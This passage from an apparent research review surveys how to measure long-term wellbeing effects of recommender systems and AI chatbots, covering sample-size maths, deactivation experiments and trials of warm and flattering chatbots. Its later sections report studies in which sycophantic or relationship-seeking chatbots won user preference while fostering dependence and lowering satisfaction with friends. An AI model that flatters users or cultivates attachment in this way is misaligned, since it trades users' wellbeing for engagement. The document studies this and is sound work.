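The final survey reached 86% of the treatment group but only 74% of the control group, perhaps because full compliance earned the treatment group $80 and the control group less than $6. Such uneven dropout can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that deactivation did nothing, and that the people who left either group were 0.55 SD less lonely than their group's average. A researcher who compared only the people who remained would find the controls about 0.1 SD lonelier, roughly the effect that Zhao and colleagues report.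 They adjusted for dropout in two ways and got similar results, but such adjustments work only if the data already collected explain who left.

Studies without random assignment avoid some of these problems, but they can't easily separate the assistant's effects from those of other causes. A panel survey does better than a one-off survey because it shows which change came first. But if a student goes through a breakup, then uses the companion more and later sees fewer friends, the order of events doesn't show that the companion was the cause.

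An experiment on the music service Pandora gives an idea of how large the error can be. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine treatment groups with different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The researchers could then check non-random methods against the experiment. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a paper from an expert workshop on testing online platforms, report that these methods often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Tracking the same people over time and including many control variables did not reliably fix this.

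Holdouts combine random assignment with ordinary use, and the people in Facebook's ad-free group didn't know they were in it. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies often keep updating the version that everyone else gets. A two-year holdout for an AI assistant might therefore compare no assistant with a series of five models, making it hard to tell which one caused any effect. Holdouts can also miss users who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed people who had used Facebook in the past month, so their comparison left out anyone whom ads had driven away for good.

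### How many people a study needs

Even if an assistant has no effect, two randomly chosen groups will differ a little by chance. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the typical size of this chance difference, called the *standard error*, is σ√(2/*n*). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect.

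A study's *power* is its probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true effect δ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold, or 2.80 in total:

δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*).

If we write *d* for the effect in SD units (δ/σ) and solve for *n*, we get

*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*² people per group.

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the common rule of thumb, which rounds 15.7 up to 16. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The unrounded formula gives 1,570 people per group for an effect of 0.1 SD, and about 39,000 for the 0.02 SD in the earlier loneliness example.

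Measuring each person more than once reduces the number of people a study needs. If researchers know how lonely people were at the start, they can subtract the part of the later differences that existed already. Adjusting for a starting score multiplies *n* by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's starting and later scores. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, which reduces the sample by 25%.

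Further surveys after the start help by averaging out good and bad days. *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials* uses a more general formula. With one starting score and *k* later ones, all equally correlated, it multiplies *n* by

(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k* − ρ².

With ρ = 0.5, the approximate number of people per group is:

| Effect | One survey at the end | Starting survey and one later survey | Starting survey and four later surveys |
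|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 131 | 65 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 590 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,360 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 29,000 | 15,000 |

McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, explains that repeated measurement is most useful for outcomes that fluctuate, such as business profits, and less useful for stable ones, such as test scores. By that reasoning, it should be more useful for measuring mood than vocabulary.

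The last column can be misleading for delayed harms because it assumes the effect is equally large in all four later surveys. Suppose a harm of 0.1 SD appears only in the fourth. The average effect across the four is then 0.025 SD, and detecting it takes about 9,400 people per group. A study with only the starting survey and that fourth survey would need 1,180. Researchers who expect a delayed harm should therefore schedule most of their surveys close to when they expect it to appear.

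Scores from dates further apart also tend to be less correlated, as Walters and colleagues found. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, used simulations and real data to test the usual assumption that this correlation stays constant regardless of the gap between dates. In long studies, experiments planned on that assumption had far too little statistical power.

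Collecting more messages from the same people adds less information than recruiting more people, because one person's messages resemble each other. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the formula for independent observations gives a sample size of 1,440 sessions per group. Once they account for repeated sessions by the same user, they need 949 users, who would produce 3,986 sessions. For the same reason, the student's 2,000 messages are closer to one observation than to 2,000.

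Researchers also have to allow for people who ignore instructions or drop out. If a fifth of the treatment group keeps using the assistant and gets no effect, the average effect shrinks from 0.1 SD to 0.08 SD, and the study needs about 2,450 people per group instead of 1,570. If a fifth of all participants also drop out, the researchers have to recruit almost 3,100 per group.

### Reading a result of "no effect"

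Suppose a trial has 250 people in each group, measures loneliness once at the end and finds zero difference between the groups. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, the trial would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. The 95% *confidence interval*, roughly the range of true effects that the data don't rule out, runs from −0.18 to 0.18 SD. The trial is evidence against a large harm, but a harm of 0.1 SD is well within this range.

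With 53,166 participants, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of ads on Facebook's monthly value. The confidence interval ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. They multiplied the standard error by 2.8, as in the formula above, to find the smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting, which was $3.18. These results make a median loss of $10 a month very unlikely, but they are consistent with a loss of $1.

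Before a study starts, researchers can state the largest harm they would consider acceptable. If the whole confidence interval lies below that harm, they have evidence that any harm is acceptably small. If it doesn't, they haven't ruled out an unacceptable harm, but that alone doesn't show that there is one.

Significant results from small studies also need care, because they can overstate the true effect. Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect 0.3 SD and found a reduction in loneliness of 0.10 SD. Surveying people at several dates made their estimate much more precise. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, compared with about 0.08 SD for a single comparison of 625 people. Even with the smaller standard error, an estimate is significant only if it is larger than about 0.09 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a significant estimate in the right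 direction would overstate it by at least three-quarters.

### How long to wait

Tests at technology companies typically last three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. Effects can keep growing for much longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that listeners' sensitivity to advertising in the Pandora experiment was three times what a month-long test would have shown.

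A longer study can also need fewer people. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. Suppose the effect on loneliness followed the same curve, so that after *t* months it was 1 − 0.5*ᵗ* of its final size. It would reach 29% of that size after half a month and 88% after three months. If the final effect were 0.1 SD, a study with one survey would need about 18,000 people per group if the survey took place after half a month, but only about 2,050 if it took place after three months.

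Nobody knows whether loneliness follows this curve. Longer studies also lose more participants and span more product updates. Surveying participants at several dates at least shows whether an effect is still growing when the study ends.

### Separating a lasting change from current use

Suppose that after three months, students with a companion are 3 points lonelier than students without one. The companion may have changed them, for instance by leading them to let friendships lapse. Or it may only be filling their evenings, and they would recover as soon as they stopped using it. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

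Google had a similar problem with *ad blindness*, in which people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of this effect varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. The slow change in users was small by comparison and hard to distinguish from these variations. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found it basically impossible to correct for the variations with statistical models (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015).

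They changed the experiment instead, showing one group the new ads for a long period, typically about three months, and the other group the usual ones. Then both groups saw the same ads, so any difference in how often they clicked during this *post-period* had to come from what they had seen before. They also made a similar comparison before the experiment to check that the groups had started out alike.

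With this design, researchers learn nothing about lasting effects until the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second comparison. Each day they picked a fresh random sample from a large pool that normally saw the old ads, and showed that sample the new ads for one day. Both the fresh sample and the long-term group saw the same thing that day, but only the long-term group had months of earlier exposure. The daily comparison let the researchers track how users changed during the experiment. The results helped persuade Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

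After the three months, researchers could take the companion away from all the students for two weeks. If the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, then 2 points depended on current use and 1 point lasted at least two weeks after use stopped. The 2 points still count as harm if people go on using the companion for years. The daily version would be harder to copy, because someone on their first day with a companion is still learning how to use it.

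What researchers give both groups in the post-period also matters. If pupils have lost the ability to solve equations, giving everyone an assistant would hide the loss, because everyone would hand in correct answers. Taking the assistant away from everyone would reveal it.

Both groups also have to use the common product in the same way. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, everyone was free to use AI again after the two-week ban, and the treatment group was still less lonely than the control group two weeks later. But the treatment group also reported using AI less in this apparent post-period, so the difference in loneliness could come from a lasting change, from lower current use, or from both.

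## Recommender systems and wellbeing

Much of the experimental evidence on how automated systems affect people over weeks or months comes from social media. A *recommender system* predicts how someone will respond to each post or video, and puts those with the strongest predicted response at the top of the feed. Platforms usually judge a recommendation by whether the person clicked, watched or liked it. This score covers a single interaction, and it can be high even when the person would have been better off doing something else.

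### Temptation and enrichment

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. *Enrichment* (*u*) is what the user really wants from the item, such as a long-term benefit, and *temptation* (*v*) is its immediate pull. The user picks the available option with the highest choice score,

λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment at the moment of choosing. One option is always something away from the platform.

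The table uses the kinds of example that Anwar and colleagues discuss, with invented numbers and λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lecture | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Off the platform: exam revision | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

A recommender that ranks by predicted clicks puts cat videos first, and the user clicks. This lowers the user's enrichment by 6 points if they would otherwise have revised for an exam, but raises it by 2 if they would otherwise have gambled. The platform logs the same success in both cases.

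Ranking by enrichment alone doesn't solve the problem. Someone who is about to gamble will ignore the lecture and gamble, so the science show is a better recommendation. The lecture works well for the student with an exam because it is dull enough that they go back to revising. Adding an option can also do harm. If the feed offers the cat videos alongside the science show, the gambler picks the cat videos and gets 2 points instead of 6. One of the three researchers rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where it had less competition.

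Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best strategy is to recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment in that round, allowing for the chance that the user does something else instead. A real platform would have to estimate enrichment, and they propose doing this by comparing people's ratings with their choices, on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate a film than when they pick one. This method beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in simulations, one of which used real film ratings but simulated clicks. It hasn't been tested on live users. The model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than Facebook or X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

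### Why a longer visit is ambiguous

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user who scrolls through a feed one item at a time. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v̄ on average, and after each one there is a probability *q* that the interest continues. Once it has gone, further items are worth nothing, but impulse may keep the user scrolling. The probability that an item triggers this impulse is *p*, which the researchers call "moreishness". Each item also costs the user *W*, the value of what they could be doing instead. The expected number of items per visit is

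1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected net value of the visit is

(v̄ − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the items they saw because they couldn't stop. With v̄ = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
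| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

Suppose a platform changes its ranking and the average visit grows from 10 items to 14. If the content became more moreish, the value of a visit fell from 5 to 1. If it held people's real interest for 14 items, the value rose from 5 to 7. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can't distinguish these cases from session lengths alone, even if its only aim is to make users happy. More moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and value can rise together up to a point and then diverge.

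The last row of the table would never occur in the model, because users foresee how a visit will go and stay away if they expect to lose by it. As moreishness increases, visits get longer, up to a point where the user abruptly quits. Regular users therefore always gain something on average, although they may gain much less than a better feed would give them. A feed can leave its regular users worse off than no feed only if they misjudge their own behaviour.

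In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found evidence that people misjudge their own social media use. The experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods, according to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use during one period. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Other participants got a tool for setting daily app limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. They cut their use substantially, although a person with perfect self-control would not have needed the tool.

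Allcott, Gentzkow and Song concluded that people pay too little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. They estimated that these problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model and doesn't measure how much happier people would be without the extra time.

### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments measure the effect on wellbeing more directly. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They showed advertisements to 1.9 million people and randomised 2,897. Deactivation improved an index of subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations.

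In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks. The control group was offered $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the groups differed for the other five. Meta, which owns both platforms, deactivated the accounts, and some of its employees are co-authors. The academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

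Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.09), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result would be significant by itself (p = 0.016), but it did not meet the researchers' threshold after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes, many of them political.

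More than a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. Leaving Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total time on apps by only 9. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The Instagram estimate therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and is weak evidence about how Instagram compares with seeing friends. If all these apps were equally bad for people, replacing one with another would show no effect.

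The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, while the benefit of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35. Differences in who uses each platform and how could plausibly explain both findings, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. The differences between the age and gender groups on Instagram could also be due to chance (p = 0.062).

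Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The experiments' estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The largest came from a study of only 140 people, so it may well be exaggerated.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A deactivation experiment takes one person off a network that their friends still use. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, instead studied what happened when Facebook arrived at whole colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in 2006. The researchers matched its arrival dates with a long-running national survey of students' health.

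The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes over time at different colleges. Suppose that average distress rises from 50 to 53 at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 48 to 50 at a college that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 point. Subtracting each college's starting score removes lasting differences between the colleges, such as one having more anxious students. Subtracting the change at the second college removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a recession.

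Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The researchers found evidence that unfavourable comparisons with other students were a cause.

The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of college. Facebook reached many selective universities early, so the estimate would be too high if pressure on their students was increasing at the same time. Researchers can check whether the colleges were following similar trends beforehand, but this can't rule out a separate change that coincided with Facebook's arrival. Survey answers could also change if students became more willing to report distress.

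Comparisons made late in the rollout can also understate a growing harm, because most of the comparison colleges already have Facebook. Suppose distress rises by 1 point when Facebook arrives and by another point the following year. A college that gets Facebook this year would then worsen by the same amount as a college that got it last year, and comparing the two would suggest no effect.

Even if the estimate is right, the study is better evidence about what happens when a social network spreads through a community than about the effect of a modern feed. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. A ranking algorithm that favoured temptation therefore could not have caused the decline.

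### The dispute over size

Many researchers doubt that social media does much harm to the average user, and the best experiment gives them some support. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark. If half of a large group left Facebook and gained 0.06 SD, leaving would explain only about 0.1% of the variation in how people felt. Heavier users did not benefit detectably more than lighter users, which is surprising if time on the platform causes the harm.

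The average may also describe few people. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Uğurel and Yabe found a similar split in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which simulated people choosing leisure trips. An ordinary recommender left 39.7% of the simulated people worse off than their own choice would have, and 43.8% better off. The researchers could count both groups because they could rerun the simulation without the recommender.

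A third doubt is whether a short break shows the lasting effect of leaving. People may feel relieved to get away from a stressful election, or satisfied that they kept a commitment, and neither feeling need last. Participants who left for six weeks were also paid $125 more than the control group, and they knew they were in an experiment. Withdrawal could bias the result in the other direction if people feel restless or cut off at first and better only later.

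The small average effect is a weaker reason for doubt when a product has very many users. If everyone's emotional state improved by 0.06 SD, about 3,000 fewer people per million would be more than 2 SD below the original average, by the same calculation as in the earlier loneliness example. The true number could be higher or lower, because people may not benefit equally.

Sceptics also cite surveys in which heavy and light users differ little in wellbeing on average. One review covered 226 studies of the correlation between use and wellbeing. But when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data, the estimates were as unreliable as those in the Pandora study, and the direction of the errors was unpredictable. This weakens the reassuring and alarming surveys equally.

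The timing of the final survey makes early withdrawal a less likely explanation for the results. The survey began on the day the accounts came back, six weeks after deactivation, and its questions covered only the previous four weeks, which excluded participants' first days without the platform. If the benefit came from avoiding election news, one might expect it to be larger among people who followed more political pages, but the researchers found no sign of this. They could not rule out that participants' awareness of the experiment influenced their answers.

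None of these replies shows what would happen if people stayed away for years, or if whole groups of friends left together. The results also may not apply to most users, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and none were under 18. The evidence for a small average harm to adults who are willing to leave Facebook is fairly good, but it doesn't support the larger claim that social media explains the decline in young people's mental health. In the United States, a measure of distress among people aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17% as large, but Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline. A five-week break from one app is too different from a whole generation adopting it over 15 years.

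### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

Deactivation experiments measure changes in people, but a recommender system also changes as it learns from them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In the experiment, a brief campaign seems to have changed the platform's recommender for weeks.

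Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user as soon as one reminder appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one video for someone who might see 400 in a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

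The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it by 14.75% during the campaign week. Total use rose by 2.18%. These are averages for the whole treatment group, although only 18.5% of it received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, then the difference faded. As expected, the campaign had no effect on users who never opened the app at night, because the boost never applied to them.

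Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Because these people rarely saw such videos, the recommender had little data showing that they liked them. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then adjusted the rest of the feed. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the treatment group's feeds than in the control group's. The shares of anime and sports were also higher, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most.

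Random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, which is surprising if the recommender had just detected a taste for it. A week of later nights may instead have started a habit, as the results of *Digital Addiction* would suggest. If people prefer gaming videos at 2 a.m., more late-night viewing would put more gaming videos in their feeds even if the recommender had learned nothing new about their interest in celebrities. Luo and colleagues argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty would have faded sooner and changed fewer categories, but a habit could produce a lasting effect across many categories.

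They also describe the change as a better match between the feed and what users want. The experiment measured engagement, not sleep or wellbeing, so it can't show that the match improved. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer use could equally mean that the feed had become harder to stop using. Reviewing the reminders would not have settled the question or revealed a problem, since each was a short video of a friendly celebrity telling people to go to bed.

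## Dependence on AI for advice and company

A chatbot company can ask users to rate each conversation as it ends. In several recent studies, researchers collected ratings like these, followed the same people for days or weeks, and found that the ratings often did not match the later outcomes.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people respond to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They adjusted one trait, which they call relationship-seeking, in Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released for anyone to modify. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, describes experiences it never had and gradually confides in the user.

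To control the trait, the researchers used a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the steering vector is another such list. Adding it to the model's own numbers makes the replies more relationship-seeking. Before adding the vector, the researchers multiplied it by a dose, λ. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is at its warmest at λ = 1, and is cold and formal at λ = −1. In a preliminary test with 297 people, relationship-seeking increased steadily across five doses, and the replies stayed coherent. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override one more easily during a chat.

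In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without access to their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and took the final survey a month later.

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared them only in the first session would have found a difference in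 engagement almost three times as large as the one in the twentieth.

Attachment followed a different course. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster with the warm ones. After a month, people who had talked to a warm version were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no clear effect on that interest a month later, so a one-session study would have missed the effect of repeated use.

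Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the approaching end of the study may explain it better than a steadily growing bond. Participants' behaviour gives some support to the finding of distress, since 44% chose to give up extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, although the researchers had not randomised people between those groups. On average, participants said goodbye to warm and cold versions at similar rates.

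The extra warmth did not improve wellbeing. Emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) differed by 0.00 SD between the warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health (loneliness and social connection) differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make a large benefit or a large harm unlikely over four weeks. Yet people's mood just after a conversation was 2.5 points better with the warm versions, though this advantage also shrank with repetition.

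Discussing personal matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health after a month, by 0.06 SD, although they found the personal conversations more engaging at first. Those who had discussed personal matters were doing about as well as people who had had only one conversation, while those who had discussed politics were doing better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct damage but took up time people could have spent in more beneficial ways. That interpretation is tentative because it again relies on comparing two groups that the researchers had not randomised.

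### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person may keep opening an app many times a day long after it has stopped being fun. In severe cases, such as drug or gambling addiction, people pursue something that gives them little pleasure and does them serious harm.

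Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in individual participants. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress. They then sorted participants by how each had changed over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less fit what the researchers call a dependency profile. Roughly 25% of people who talked to a warm version fit this profile, compared with roughly 21% of those who talked to a cold one, which is one extra case for every 23 people. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and those who discussed politics with a cold one, at one extra case for every 11 people.

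This pattern appears only when researchers compare two trends in the same person, so a rating from one conversation can't reveal it. But fitting the profile is far from a diagnosis. Ratings fluctuate, so some people will fit it by chance. The warm versions also started with higher ratings and had further to fall, which by itself would put more of their users in the "liking fell" row. Sadness at the end of a conversation is an indirect measure of wanting, and the study fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so nobody could show stronger wanting by using it more.

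Falling pleasure and rising attachment can also have an innocent explanation, since the excitement of a new friendship wears off while the bond grows. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy friendship people also come to feel better understood. In their trial, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. The distinction is reasonable, but wellbeing was no worse with the warm versions, so the trial is better evidence of a habit that brings little benefit than of a harmful one. Such a habit does little harm at ten minutes a day, but it might do much more at three hours a day if it replaced sleep or time with friends. The trial did not test use that heavy.

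### Moderate doses had the largest effect

Kirk and colleagues found that engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5, rather than rising steadily with the chatbot's warmth. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers compare this with the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The study tested only five levels of warmth, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

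Because of this curve, a harm measure that only counts signs of warmth can rank the versions wrongly. A judge that penalised each simulated emotion or claim of lived experience would rate λ = 1 as the most worrying version, although people became more attached at λ = 0.5. A study that compared only the default model with the most extreme version could also underestimate the effect of a moderate one.

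Moderate warmth was close to what companies were already selling. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to rate relationship-seeking in 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by almost one point a year, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. If the trend has continued, newer models are closer to the peak.

### Three weeks of flattery

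People can also like a chatbot because it agrees with them. In a study published in *Science*, users of a flattering chatbot became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute, yet they still preferred it to a less agreeable one (Stanford University, 2026).

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed the effects of flattery for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about situations chosen because uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions, and a second step removed any remaining praise from the neutral one's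 replies.

If people had rated each conversation when it ended, the flattering chatbot would have scored higher every time. They found it more helpful and more understanding, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, they came to feel slightly better understood by it, whereas participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to feel less understood. The difference may be due to the topics, since about half of the people in the earlier trial were discussing politics. People may also tire of agreement more slowly than of jokes and simulated emotion.

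But people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives away from it, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so a count of meetings with friends would have missed this difference. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the flattering group. This explanation fits a separate experiment with 592 people, in which participants expected, after one flattering conversation, that getting a friend or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort.

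The trial can't show whether the flattering chatbot made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI, because the question about social satisfaction was in the weekly surveys and the group with no chatbot took only the first and last surveys. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral chatbot may have raised it. The researchers had also classed this outcome as exploratory. Among their main outcomes, the flattering chatbot had no clear effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them, but it made people more inclined to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family.

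Letting users choose would not avoid the problem. When another 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Following advice without lasting benefit

If people follow a chatbot's advice, the quality of that advice should affect their lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 participants. British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

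An automated judge checked each reply before participants saw it, and the system replaced any that the judge flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that only 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one of these replies. The advice was very safe by the usual per-interaction score.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. These are self-reports, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some of the advice may have been as minor as trying a new recipe. The people who had discussed their problems were doing no better or worse than those who had discussed hobbies.

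Talking about personal problems lowered people's wellbeing, perhaps because spending 20 minutes on a bad marriage or a health scare is unpleasant. The dip had gone by the second survey, so a measure based on mood at the end of the conversation would have overstated the harm.

Although the trial found no later difference, there may have been small effects. If its nine groups were of equal size, the hobby group had about 256 people, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.19 SD, before any adjustment for starting scores. The effects of good and bad advice could also have cancelled out in the average. And one conversation is weak evidence about someone who consults a chatbot before every decision. Luettgau and colleagues avoided studying intensive use or people in crisis, partly for ethical reasons.

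One result suggested a lasting benefit. People whose chatbot had access to their questionnaire answers followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and later reported higher wellbeing than people who received advice without personal details.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Most people don't use AI assistants for company. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of the 625 ChatGPT users said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment did not collect a rating after each conversation, but users would probably rate a good recipe or a useful list of ideas for work highly, and a reviewer of the transcript would find nothing wrong with either.

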